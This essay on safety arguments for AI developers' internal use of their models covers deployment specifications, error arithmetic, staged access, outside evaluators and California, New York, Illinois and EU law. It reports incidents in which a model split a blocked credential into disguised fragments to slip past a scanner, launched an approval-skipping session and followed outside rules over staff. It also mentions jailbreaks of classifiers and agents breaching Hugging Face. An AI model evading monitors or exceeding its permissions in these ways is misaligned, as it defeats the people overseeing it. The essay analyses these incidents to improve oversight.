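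Barrett and colleagues want the description to go beyond a list of components and include where goals come from, where planning happens and how people can affect both. Two systems might have identical components even though a person approves each new sub-goal in one and the agent writes its own in the other.

### Item by item

The specification should begin with the exact version of the model and every variant that staff can select. Internal models change often, through short-lived variants and experiments. Delaney and colleagues would let a developer report only on the riskiest one and explain why the argument extends to the others. This saves a lot of work, but the riskiest model may not be the same for every harm. An old helpful-only model might be the worst for misuse by an employee, while the newest model, with all its refusals, might be the worst for sabotage.

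The developer should list the tools an agent can use, because they determine what it can do if it acts on a bad idea. The developer should also specify how long memory lasts, whether agents share it and who can erase it, because these determine how long a bad idea can continue to influence what agents do.

For users, Charnock and colleagues suggest disclosing roughly how many employees have access, how senior they are and whether access comes in tiers. More users mean more chances of misuse and a wider variety of instructions. Seniority matters because a new employee may not recognise a dangerous change. The organisational limit should also match the access the network allows. A policy that names one division does not confine the deployment to that division if the staff accounts can reach the whole company's code.

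A bounded internal context would have to list which tasks are permitted and which are forbidden. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer might prohibit uses such as putting code into production autonomously, using customer data without supervision, modifying the model's own weights and accessing clusters of AI chips. A ban on cluster access would have ruled out the debugging job described in the first section, in which an Anthropic engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster to find out why training jobs were crashing. A more useful rule would let the model read a job's status but require a person's approval before it changes the job's settings.

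A bounded context must specify permissions separately from the task, because an agent with a legitimate task can have far more access than it needs. In one scenario that Barrett and colleagues describe, a security engineer uses an AI tool to look for vulnerabilities in a large codebase. Because the matter seems urgent, the engineer gives the tool broad access and rushes its patch through. The patch fixes the original problem and passes its tests, but introduces a subtle weakness that attackers later exploit. The tool could have found the vulnerability with read access alone. It needed write access only for the patch, which could have waited for a proper review.

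The permissions should also cover what an agent may delegate. When OpenAI tested its new safeguards on the model it had paused, one action the safeguards missed was the model launching another coding session with an option that skips approval prompts, which it didn't need for the task. OpenAI judged this low in severity. Even so, restrictions on an agent do little to limit what it can do if it can start another agent with fewer restrictions.

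Autonomy is how long an agent works without a person steering it, which Charnock and colleagues would report in seconds, minutes, hours or days. The length of a run affects the claim in two ways. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and checks on single actions become less useful. When a scanner blocked the paused model from using an access credential, the model split the credential into two disguised fragments and rejoined them when the program ran, so each step could look harmless. OpenAI now monitors the whole sequence of actions, and a specification that permits long runs should require the same.

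For oversight, the developer has to specify who sees what, how soon, and who can stop the system. One measure Charnock and colleagues propose is the share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews, along with the method of review. OpenAI's monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may continue if the alarm was false. This is a sensible way to handle frequent false alarms, but the user wants the task finished, so another person should decide whether to continue if the agent was accessing somebody else's system.

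The context should list the outside destinations the model may connect to. IT之家 reports that once a model is deployed internally, OpenAI concentrates on preventing it from bypassing restrictions, leaking data or sending sensitive information to unauthorised destinations. Nobody can prevent the last of these without knowing which destinations are authorised. The list has to include indirect routes, such as the shared software service that OpenAI's agents used in July. It also has to cover incoming material, which can contain instructions. The paused model, for example, posted its results publicly because it followed a competition's rules over those of OpenAI's staff.

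Finally, the argument needs an end date. Even if the model's weights stay the same, employees learn to get more out of it, and the surrounding software improves. An end date ensures that someone reviews the argument even if no single change seemed important enough to prompt a review.

The right entries will differ between companies. Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal to turn safety case arguments into fixed standards, because the main advantage of safety cases is that they adapt to a particular setting. A regulator could reasonably require every developer to specify a maximum number of agents, but it would be odd to give them all the same maximum.

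### Why scale belongs in the context

The number of agents is easy to leave out, since adding another copy of an approved agent doesn't seem to change anything. Some invented figures show why it does. Suppose each agent takes 200 actions a day, and one action in 10 million is a serious error that nobody detects in time. The expected number of such errors in a year is:

agents × 200 × 365 ÷ 10,000,000

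This gives about 2 serious errors a year with 300 agents and about 219 with 30,000, although the model, the tools and the error rate are the same. A company that could tolerate two serious errors a year might not survive 219. To get back to two with 30,000 agents, it would need an error rate of one in a billion.

The larger number of agents is realistic, since Anthropic reported about 30,000 on its main internal platform in August. The other figures are illustrative. Nobody has published a rate of serious undetected errors, and measuring one would be hard because people can count these errors only after finding them some other way.

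The average also doesn't show whether errors are spread out over time or clustered. Copies of one model share their weights, so a situation that causes an error in one copy may cause it in thousands at once. A company might see no serious errors for a year and then hundreds in an afternoon, after someone changes a file that every agent reads. The specification should therefore limit both how many agents run at once and how many can act on the same system. A developer could also give a new instruction to a few agents before the rest.

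### A worked example

Suppose a company claims "our coding agent is safe for internal use". A reviewer can't test this claim, because it could refer to a tool that suggests the next line of code or to thousands of agents with administrator access. The following invented context narrows the claim.

| Item | Context for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Model | One named version, with the public product's refusals |
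| Tools and memory | Editor, test runner and code search; no memory after a session ends |
| Users | 400 engineers in one product division |
| Tasks | Fixing bugs, writing tests and tidying code; nothing involving logins, payments or the update system |
| Permissions | Can read two code repositories and propose changes; can't merge them or start other agents |
| Autonomy | Up to two hours without human input |
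| Instances | At most 300 at once |
| Oversight | A second engineer reviews every change; a monitor follows whole sessions; staff on duty can stop all agents within five minutes |
| Outside connections | Only a read-only copy of approved software packages |
| Duration | 1 March to 31 May, or until a listed change |

The company can now make a claim that someone could dispute: if it gives its engineers the agent on these terms, the chance that the agents cause more than $10 million of damage by 31 May is below one in 1,000.

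In Claims-Arguments-Evidence form, the next step is to divide the claim. The agents could do the damage through code that people merge, by exceeding their permissions, or by getting a person to do something for them. They could also do it because staff used them outside the stated limits. If C, E, P and L are damage by these four routes, then the chance of damage D satisfies:

P(D) ≤ P(C) + P(E) + P(P) + P(L)

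If each term on the right is below one in 4,000, the total is below one in 1,000. This is true even if the four kinds of failure tend to happen together, so the company doesn't have to show that they are independent.

| Sub-claim: damage is unlikely through... | Evidence needed | Argument connecting them |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code | Trials with flaws planted in real proposals; drills in undoing a release | Reviewers had their normal workload and didn't know which changes had flaws; new code reaches 1% of customers first |
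| Exceeded permissions | Attempts by people and strong models to break out; timed drills in stopping all agents | The attackers had the same setup and more time than a working agent |
| People acting for the agent | Trials in which agents ask engineers for passwords or to run commands; records of real requests | Engineers didn't know about the trials, and risky commands need separate approval |
| Use outside the limits | Automatic inventory of agents, versions and permissions; audits of random sessions | The inventory comes from the infrastructure, so it includes agents that nobody reported |

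DeepMind's case often lacked the explanation given in the last column. Barrett and colleagues found evidence attached directly to claims, with no account of why it supported them. They also looked for "side-warrants", which justify a step in the argument, for example by showing that the sub-claims cover every possibility. If an early draft of this example had left out the sub-claim about the agent acting through people, a reviewer could raise a defeater by pointing out that an agent that can't run a forbidden command might persuade an engineer to run it. The company would then have to add the sub-claim or explain why this couldn't happen.

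The context also determines how good the evidence has to be. Suppose 300 agents each propose five changes a day, or 138,000 over the three months, and one in 10,000 has a serious flaw, which makes about 14 flawed changes. If reviewers caught 96% of the planted flaws in the trials and do as well with real ones, they would miss about one flawed change every five or six months. Most such flaws wouldn't cost $10 million, but review alone can't support a figure of one in 4,000. The company also needs the gradual release to customers, and evidence that it can reverse a release quickly.

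The one in 4,000 chance would be a judgement based on how often each barrier fails in trials, since three months of observation could not confirm it. It could be badly wrong if the barriers fail together. The figure is still useful because a reviewer can see which assumption to challenge.

None of the four sub-claims is about the model's motives, but evidence about motives could strengthen them. One source is what Delaney and colleagues call "honeypot" experiments, which give a model an apparently unmonitored chance to act against its developer. The barriers are less likely to fail if the model rarely tries to break out. For an agent with such narrow permissions, the company can treat this evidence as extra support. It would need a much stronger argument about motive for an agent that could rewrite its own monitor, because fewer barriers would be left.

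### When to reopen the argument

Engineers call a safety case that sits unread after approval "shelf-ware", a term Feakins and colleagues take from earlier criticism by the safety engineer Tim Kelly. To avoid this, a developer can list in advance the changes that would require reopening the argument. Barrett and colleagues suggest model updates, jumps in capability, wider deployment and new information about threats. Delaney and colleagues would reopen it when means, motive or opportunity increases, or after a significant unforeseen incident.

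For the coding agent, the list might look like this:

| Change | What may no longer hold | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained model | Break-out attempts and planted-flaw trials | Repeat both before the switch |
| New tool | The limits on what an agent can reach | Repeat the break-out attempts with the tool connected |
| New users or wider permissions | All four sub-claims, to different degrees | Keep the old limits until someone accepts the revised argument |
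| More agents | Expected number of errors; reviewers' workload | Recalculate, and repeat the review trials at the higher workload |
| Replaced or weakened monitor | Time to detect and stop an agent | Repeat the drills |
| Agent outside its permissions | The claim that the barriers work | Stop similar agents and investigate |
| Serious incident at another company | Assumptions about how models behave | Check whether the same thing could happen here |

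The developer usually doesn't have to redo everything. Delaney and colleagues let it reuse expensive tests that are recent and still valid, and ask only for a targeted update when a change partly invalidates the case. Dividing the case into sub-claims helps because it shows which evidence depends on which condition. The reason for leaving out a test can also supply a condition. METR, for example, explained that some sabotage tests of GPT-5 were unnecessary because the model had limited ability to act as an agent. The same reasoning implies that a more capable successor needs those tests.

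Delaney and colleagues' 14-day limit for updates suits surprises better than planned changes. After an incident, a developer needs time to find out what happened. But it can revise the argument before it makes a planned change, such as connecting a new tool or tripling the number of agents. In the illustration above, 30,000 agents would make about eight serious undetected errors in 14 days.

Delaney and colleagues rely on a report every three months to address small changes that add up. A developer could also compare each new configuration with the one the argument originally covered, rather than with last week's, and limit how many additions it accepts before somebody reviews them together.

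### How practice drifts

Staff could also create unsafe conditions through ordinary changes that would not appear on such a list. An engineer might turn off confirmation prompts because they interrupt the work, reuse a production password in a test environment, or make a monitor less sensitive because it raises too many alarms. Barrett and colleagues include all three among their examples. Each change has a sensible local reason but leaves the written context unchanged.

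Making such shortcuts impossible or visible will help more than a rule against them. If the tool gateway blocks any agent whose monitor is off, the limit no longer depends on anyone remembering it. When people need exceptions, the system can record each one and end it automatically after a day.

Practice can drift while everyone follows the rules, which leaves no exception to record. Reviewers might approve every change, as the specification requires, but spend two minutes on each instead of twelve. The developer could watch for this by measuring review times and continuing to plant flaws for reviewers to find. If reviewers used to catch 96% of the flaws and now catch 80%, they miss five times as many, and the developer needs to reopen the argument.

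Barrett and colleagues want developers to collect near misses and odd behaviour as well, and to use them to update the risk assessment. Staff are more likely to report these if they don't expect punishment. If a developer removes a team's access after every reported near miss, it will soon receive fewer reports, though near misses will probably still be happening.

### Evidence that comes only from use

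Some of the evidence for an internal safety argument has to come from internal use, so the best available approach is to widen access in stages, each limited enough that the evidence already collected can justify it.

OpenAI did something like this with its long-running model. After the pause, it trained the model to keep to its instructions for longer, tested the new safeguards and restored only limited access. Several weeks later, it reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, which is a strong argument for starting with a limited deployment.

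But "limited" has to cover what the model can do as well as how many people can use it. OpenAI could not reverse the effects of the model's GitHub post, so the first stage should exclude actions that can't be undone, even if only five people have access.

For the coding agent, a developer might begin with 20 engineers and an agent that can only read code and suggest changes in a copy of the repository. At the next stage, the agent could propose changes to the real repository. Later stages could include more engineers, allow longer runs and use more agents, preferably introducing these changes separately so that the developer can tell which one caused a new problem. Each stage should have conditions for advancing to the next stage and for returning to an earlier one.

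The possible size of each step depends partly on how many sessions have passed without a serious event. If n independent sessions pass without one, we can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. Suppose the 20 engineers each run ten sessions a day for 30 days, and none of the 6,000 sessions has a serious event. The rate could still be as high as one in 2,000. At that rate, 400 engineers running 4,000 sessions a day would see an average of two serious events a day.

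A clean first stage doesn't by itself justify giving the agent to twenty times as many people. The developer can take smaller steps, or make sure a serious event at the next stage could still be reversed. It can also test the safeguards with deliberate attacks to learn faster than it would from ordinary work.

The calculation assumes that the developer would notice a serious event and that later sessions resemble earlier ones. The second assumption would fail if the model behaved well because it recognised the trial, or if a failure appeared only in runs longer than the first stage allowed. Staged access limits the harm such failures can do before someone finds them, but it can't guarantee that an early stage will reveal them.

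### Safeguards that models help to build

A developer may use the same model, or a closely related one, to write the monitor, grade the tests and review the safety argument. If the model has a blind spot, all three may share it. Barrett and colleagues point out that this problem can recur endlessly, because whatever checks the evaluation also needs checking.

A developer can at least find out where the checks overlap by recording which model wrote or changed each safeguard. It can also forbid a model from editing the tests that determine its permissions. People can write the most important parts, such as the command that stops the agents, and keep them small enough for a person to understand completely.

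A developer can also use planted flaws to test whether two AI reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose it hides 200 flaws in code and each reviewer misses 20. If their mistakes were unrelated, about two flaws would get past both. If 12 get past both, the second reviewer adds much less protection than its own score suggests. The developer might do better with a weaker second reviewer that makes different mistakes, perhaps one from another company.

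This method covers only the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to plant, so people with no stake in the result should choose some of the flaws. Outsiders can find things that insiders have stopped noticing. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. ITPro reports that the nonprofit Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols, which matter because an assessor who hopes to be hired by the company isn't independent.

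Complete independence probably isn't achievable, since outside investigators use AI models too. A developer should therefore be less confident in any conclusion that rests on one model's judgement of itself, and avoid granting permissions that would be dangerous if that judgement were wrong.

### Work that resists a list

A robotaxi only carries passengers, but employees use a general-purpose model for whatever work comes up, so a fixed list of permitted tasks would soon be out of date. A strict list would also block useful work, and staff would get around it by describing their tasks in whatever terms would be approved. A list loose enough to avoid this would include categories like "engineering support", which exclude almost nothing.

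Limiting what an agent can affect works better. The coding agent in the example could help with a task nobody had thought of, as long as it stayed within the two repositories and a second engineer reviewed the result. The developer doesn't have to predict every request, because the worst outcome depends mostly on the agent's permissions. The developer still needs a short list of forbidden tasks to cover harms that require no special access, such as advice on making a weapon.

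The developer needs a default for actions that are neither clearly permitted nor clearly forbidden. If the work can affect training, monitors, model weights or outside systems, the safer default is for the agent to wait until someone with authority approves it. Otherwise, the agent can go ahead. Barrett and colleagues judge how much rigour a case needs by the severity of the possible harm, how exposed people and systems are to it, and how well anyone could control it once it began. The same criteria could decide which default applies. A wrong figure in a draft budget does limited harm and is easy to correct, whereas a bad change to an update system can reach millions of machines before anyone reads the alert.

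Permissions aren't enough, because the safety evidence still comes from particular tasks. If the developer tested the agent on bug fixes and a third of its sessions now involve analysing customer data, the developer has little evidence about those sessions, even if they all stay within the permissions. The developer should therefore regularly sample what employees ask for and compare it with what the tests covered. When a new kind of work becomes common, the developer can add tests for it or stop the agent from doing it.

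## What the law requires and how outsiders can check

Laws in three American states and the European Union now require developers to tell officials something about internal use, mostly through a report on the risk. Only the EU's rules come close to requiring an argument that the risk is acceptable, and lawyers disagree about whether those rules cover a model used only by its developer. Even if a developer described its internal use perfectly, nobody outside the company would know if it then ignored the description.

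### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, has applied since the start of 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers". The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines these as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

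Each of these companies must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, two of which are explicitly about internal use. The company must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally", and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

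The company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public can't read these summaries. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill would have made internal risk assessments public, but lawmakers removed that requirement. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company covered.

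The same amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, even though contractors also use internal models. A contractor who noticed early in 2026 that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were not running on contractors' chats would have had no protection under SB 53 for reporting it.

California's SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so internal use does not count as deployment. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model. Anthropic would therefore not need to publish one for Model 2, which it plans to keep for its own staff.

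The rules on reporting incidents also leave out a lot. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but most of the definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are not known to have injured anyone, and the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI's duty to report the breach would therefore depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI itself, and on how much that raised the risk. OpenAI announced the breach, but the law may not have required it to report what is the most serious known incident involving an internal model.

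The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies California's duties on internal use almost word for word but gives officials more power. A developer that wants a reporting schedule other than every three months needs the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and penalties rise to $3 million after the first violation. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, so officials will know which companies to watch.

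New York's law covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A developer could argue that the law doesn't cover a model used only by its staff in San Francisco. That argument would be much weaker if one engineer in a New York office had access.

### Whether Illinois's audits reach internal use

Illinois has gone further than either. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a law firm's summary, describes SB 315 as the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first becomes large enough to need one, whichever is later.

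The audits cover internal use through a cross-reference. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the auditor to check compliance with the section that contains the framework duties. That section includes the same two topics on internal use as California's law and requires the same regular summaries to the state.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read these materials on the developer's premises and take no notes away. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

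An auditor checks whether the developer has complied, which is different from checking whether the model is safe to use. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to hold a review before any large internal deployment. The auditor can find out whether the reviews took place and whether the people responsible had real authority, but the developer could still pass if every review reached the wrong conclusion.

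### The European dispute

The EU's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. If a model poses "systemic risk", the provider must assess and mitigate the risks from its development and use. Once a model is on the European market, these duties seem to cover the developer's own use of it, because the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, defines "use" to include use by the signatory. It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that never reaches the market.

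The legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) treats this question as open and sets out the provisions on each side. Pistillo also co-wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors*.

The Act applies to providers who put an AI system "into service", which includes supplying it for their own use in the Union. A developer that gives its engineers in Paris a coding agent has apparently done this. However, the agent is a system, and the duties on systemic risk apply to models. Kwon and Casper read the Act as also covering a general-purpose model once its developer integrates the model into such a system.

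The Act could cover the system in two other ways. It applies to organisations in the Union that use AI systems, and to systems outside the Union whose output people use inside it. The second provision could reach a company with no European staff. If an agent in California writes code that runs in a product sold in Germany, one could argue that its output is used in Germany. This reading stretches the word "output", and a company would surely contest it.

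Opponents can cite Recital 97 of the Act, which exempts a provider's own model from the duties on models when the provider uses it for purely internal processes. The exemption applies only if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and the use doesn't affect people's rights. An agent that only pays the company's invoices might qualify, but one that writes a commercial chatbot's code or tests its safety probably wouldn't.

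They can also cite two exemptions for research. One of these, Article 2(6), exempts systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper consider this exemption narrow, and for most frontier models they must be right, since a model that also drafts contracts has more than one purpose. Pistillo regards the argument based on this exemption as the most complex of the objections. A developer that trained a model only to do AI research would have a much better claim to the exemption, and AI research is the kind of internal use that worries people most.

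Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. A developer might argue that this covers everything it does before release. But if giving a system to its own staff counts as putting it into service, the exemption ends on the first day they use it for practical work. Article 2(8) can't settle whether internal use counts, because the scope of the exemption depends on that question.

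Pistillo argues that the provisions can fit together, with the exemptions limiting the general rule without cancelling it. That seems the most natural reading for ordinary work done in Europe. The argument that the Act applies is weakest for a model built only for AI research and used only outside the EU, and a developer that wanted to avoid the Act could arrange its work that way.

### A duty to report and a duty to justify

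A developer can fulfil a duty to report by describing a risk accurately, even if the risk is far too high. If the developer must also justify using a model internally, it has to give reasons for thinking the risk is acceptable, which someone else can then reject. A safety argument for internal use sets out those reasons.

| Law or code | Applies from | What it requires on internal use | Must the developer show that the use is safe enough? |
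|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 2026 | A public framework; a review before extensive internal use; confidential summaries | No, but it must follow its own framework |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The same, with more control by officials | No, but it must follow its own framework |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | The same, with a yearly outside audit | No; the auditor checks compliance |
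| EU AI Act | August 2025 | Assessment and mitigation of systemic risk; disputed for models that stay internal | Partly, since it must mitigate the risk |
| EU Code of Practice | On signing (published July 2025) | A report on the model's uses, including its use in building and checking other models | Yes, in a written justification, but mainly for models on the market |

The state laws can make a company's own promises legally binding. If a company's framework commits it to finishing a safety argument before its staff use a model, then starting early breaks the law. But the states set no minimum for what a company must promise. A company can lower its risk of a penalty by committing to less, which gives it some reason to write vaguely. OpenAI's framework, for example, covers internal use only "in some cases".

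The Code of Practice is the strongest of these texts. Delaney and colleagues point out that signatories must justify in detail why a model's systemic risks are acceptable, which is close to making a safety case. Signatories must also protect against insider threats, including theft or sabotage by the models themselves. The Code's weakness is that the detailed report is due only when a developer places a model on the market, according to Kwon and Casper. For purely internal systems, they write, the main document is the company's general framework. A model could therefore work on the developer's training code for months before anyone had to justify its use.

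### What officials can't see

Kwon and Casper group the shortcomings of these laws into three gaps and trace all three to rules designed for products. Such rules are based on the assumption that a company develops a product before selling it and that the danger begins with the sale.

The first gap is in scope. For instance, no state defines "extensively". The internal model behind most of the July breach was in extensive use only if one counts agents rather than staff.

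A second problem comes from tying compliance to fixed dates. A company can retrain an internal model or connect it to new systems at any time, because no customers need a stable version. California and New York don't define which changes require a new disclosure between the regular summaries. The EU requires a new assessment after a material change, but lets the provider decide what is material.

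The third gap is information. When a company releases a model, users complain, researchers test it and journalists write about it. Internal use gets none of this outside scrutiny, so officials depend on what the company tells them, and the states ask for summaries but not the test data behind them. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which oversight needs information that only oversight could obtain. For example, a federal bill introduced in September 2025 would let officials demand code, data and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. The bill's penalties would also apply only to models released externally.

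They contrast this with nuclear power, where inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies submit trial plans before testing begins. Both comparisons support earlier access, though a reactor inspector knows much better than an AI inspector what a fault looks like. Illinois's audits will narrow the gap with these industries somewhat from 2028.

### What developers could disclose

The laws largely let developers decide what their reports contain, so researchers have proposed what should be in them. Charnock and colleagues group their proposed disclosures into four categories and consider the drawbacks of each.

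| Category | Examples | Main cost | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on coding and research benchmarks; how internal models relate to public ones; their share of computing power | Reveals strategy, such as a new training run | Tell regulators first and the public later, or publish rounded figures |
| Usage | Kinds of task; length of unsupervised work; share of training changes that an expert reviews | Reveals working methods; may attract criticism | A general public summary, with details for trusted outsiders |
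| Safety mitigations | Monitors and controls; attempts to defeat them; results of misalignment tests | Shows attackers where to look | Redaction and secure sharing |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; planned responses to worrying behaviour | Exposes weak procedures | Confidential review |

If a company will answer only a few of their questions, they would start with four: what behaviour it watches for and how it would respond, how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones, what safeguards it has, and how much of the training pipeline human experts review. These are sensible choices because each answer directly helps outsiders judge whether a safety argument for the public product could cover the internal use.

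Their list is weaker on scale. They considered asking how many internal deployments are active at once, but gave this question a lower priority than those about tasks, autonomy and monitoring. A developer could therefore give the same answers to all four priority questions whether it ran 300 agents or 30,000.

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report after any significant change in internal use, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. They prefer a separate report over a chapter in a released model's system card, because a system card would leave out work unrelated to that release. They admit that frequent changes could lead companies to rush their reports.

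The reporting standard from Delaney and colleagues is more demanding because it requires an argument. The developer must write a safety case for a new or riskier internal model and keep the case current through 14-day updates and three-monthly reports. It must include the strongest counterarguments to its own conclusion and explain any evidence it leaves out, so that readers can tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. A technical annex gives the prompts and scoring rules for each test.

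Evidence about insider threats would go into a separate annex that only regulators see. It would cover how the company vets staff, how many people have each level of access and how it detects misuse. Delaney and colleagues compare this evidence to penetration test results, which companies rarely publish.

The safety case has to show that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of tools already available to the public. This standard is strict for sabotage of the company's own research, because a public chatbot can hardly affect that research, so nearly all the risk is additional. For help with weapons, a riskier public release makes the standard easier to meet, which is the same odd effect that the scope test has.

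No law requires a company to use this standard. But New York's office may write rules to implement the RAISE Act and may consider additional reporting requirements. It could plausibly ask companies for their reasoning as well as their conclusions. That would move New York closer to a duty to justify without a new statute, although the office still couldn't refuse permission.

### Secrets, rivals and honest mistakes

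Developers have real reasons to keep some of this information private. If a company reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to internal research, its rivals may do the same, and Charnock and colleagues accept that disclosure could speed up the race it is meant to make safer. Describing a monitor also helps anyone who wants to evade it, which could include the monitored model if the description ends up in its training data or in documents it can search.

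These are good arguments against publishing everything, but much weaker ones against telling a regulator in confidence. However, few people read confidential reports. California's reports go to an emergency agency, and the outside researchers most likely to notice a bad argument never see them. Publishing the claim and the main reasoning but withholding thresholds and the details of safeguards would reduce security only a little and let more people find mistakes.

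Disclosure can also discourage a developer from searching hard for problems if it expects to publish whatever it finds. Charnock and colleagues suggest confidential reviews, which may ease worries about reputation but can't remove the fear that a regulator will act on the findings. Another risk of disclosure is that companies will use a competitor's poor practices to excuse their own.

Readers can't check a report against systems they can't see. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their published frameworks leave a record that regulators can use later. California also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

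This may deter lies, but it does much less about honest mistakes. Anthropic may not have meant to mislead anyone about the filters missing from contractors' chats, but somebody would have had to look at the contractors' system to find that error.

Some outsiders have had this kind of access. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers. The testers found ways around these classifiers, including universal jailbreaks, which defeat a safeguard across many kinds of request. The companies used the results to strengthen their defences.

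### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. He committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment.

In November, OpenAI appointed its four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They can see unfinished models, source code and monitoring systems when an assessment requires it. Apollo's team is staying for four months.

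This is much better access than a reader of risk reports gets, and it suits internal use well. An evaluator who can watch the monitoring system at work can check whether it covers every agent, instead of taking the developer's word for it. Over four months, the evaluator can also see permissions change, which they would probably miss in a visit of a few days.

One objection is that OpenAI chose its own examiners and decides what they may see. An organisation that publishes a harsh report may not be invited back, and METR acknowledged a version of this pressure in its report on the Hugging Face breach. The cooling-off periods in OpenAI's protocols reduce the temptation to seek a job at the company, but not the temptation to protect future access.

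The need for competent evaluators makes strict independence hard to require. Few organisations can assess a frontier developer's monitoring, and most of those that can have worked with the developers before. A rule that excluded all of them would leave independent evaluators who missed problems. It would help more to have someone other than the developer choose evaluators from a qualified list, and to let the evaluators publish their conclusions without the developer's consent.

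An Illinois auditor has a legal right to the necessary materials, and the company can't cancel the audit because it dislikes the result, but the auditor checks only compliance. OpenAI's embedded evaluators can investigate whether a safety claim is true, but they are there only because the company agreed to it. An evaluator with the auditor's legal rights and the embedded evaluators' ability to investigate safety claims could properly test a safety argument for internal use, but no current law creates such a role.

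METR has not yet reported on the monitoring at OpenAI, so it is still unclear what evaluators can find under the arrangement or how freely they can publish their findings.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company could apply all three to its internal use of models, and an auditor with broad access might see more than the states' summaries contain. But none is specific to internal use, and nobody can enforce the accord in court.

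The accord does not replace the state laws. Federal law can override SB 53, but the accord is a voluntary agreement, not federal law. A company that signed the accord must still submit its summaries to California, and must do the same for New York from January.
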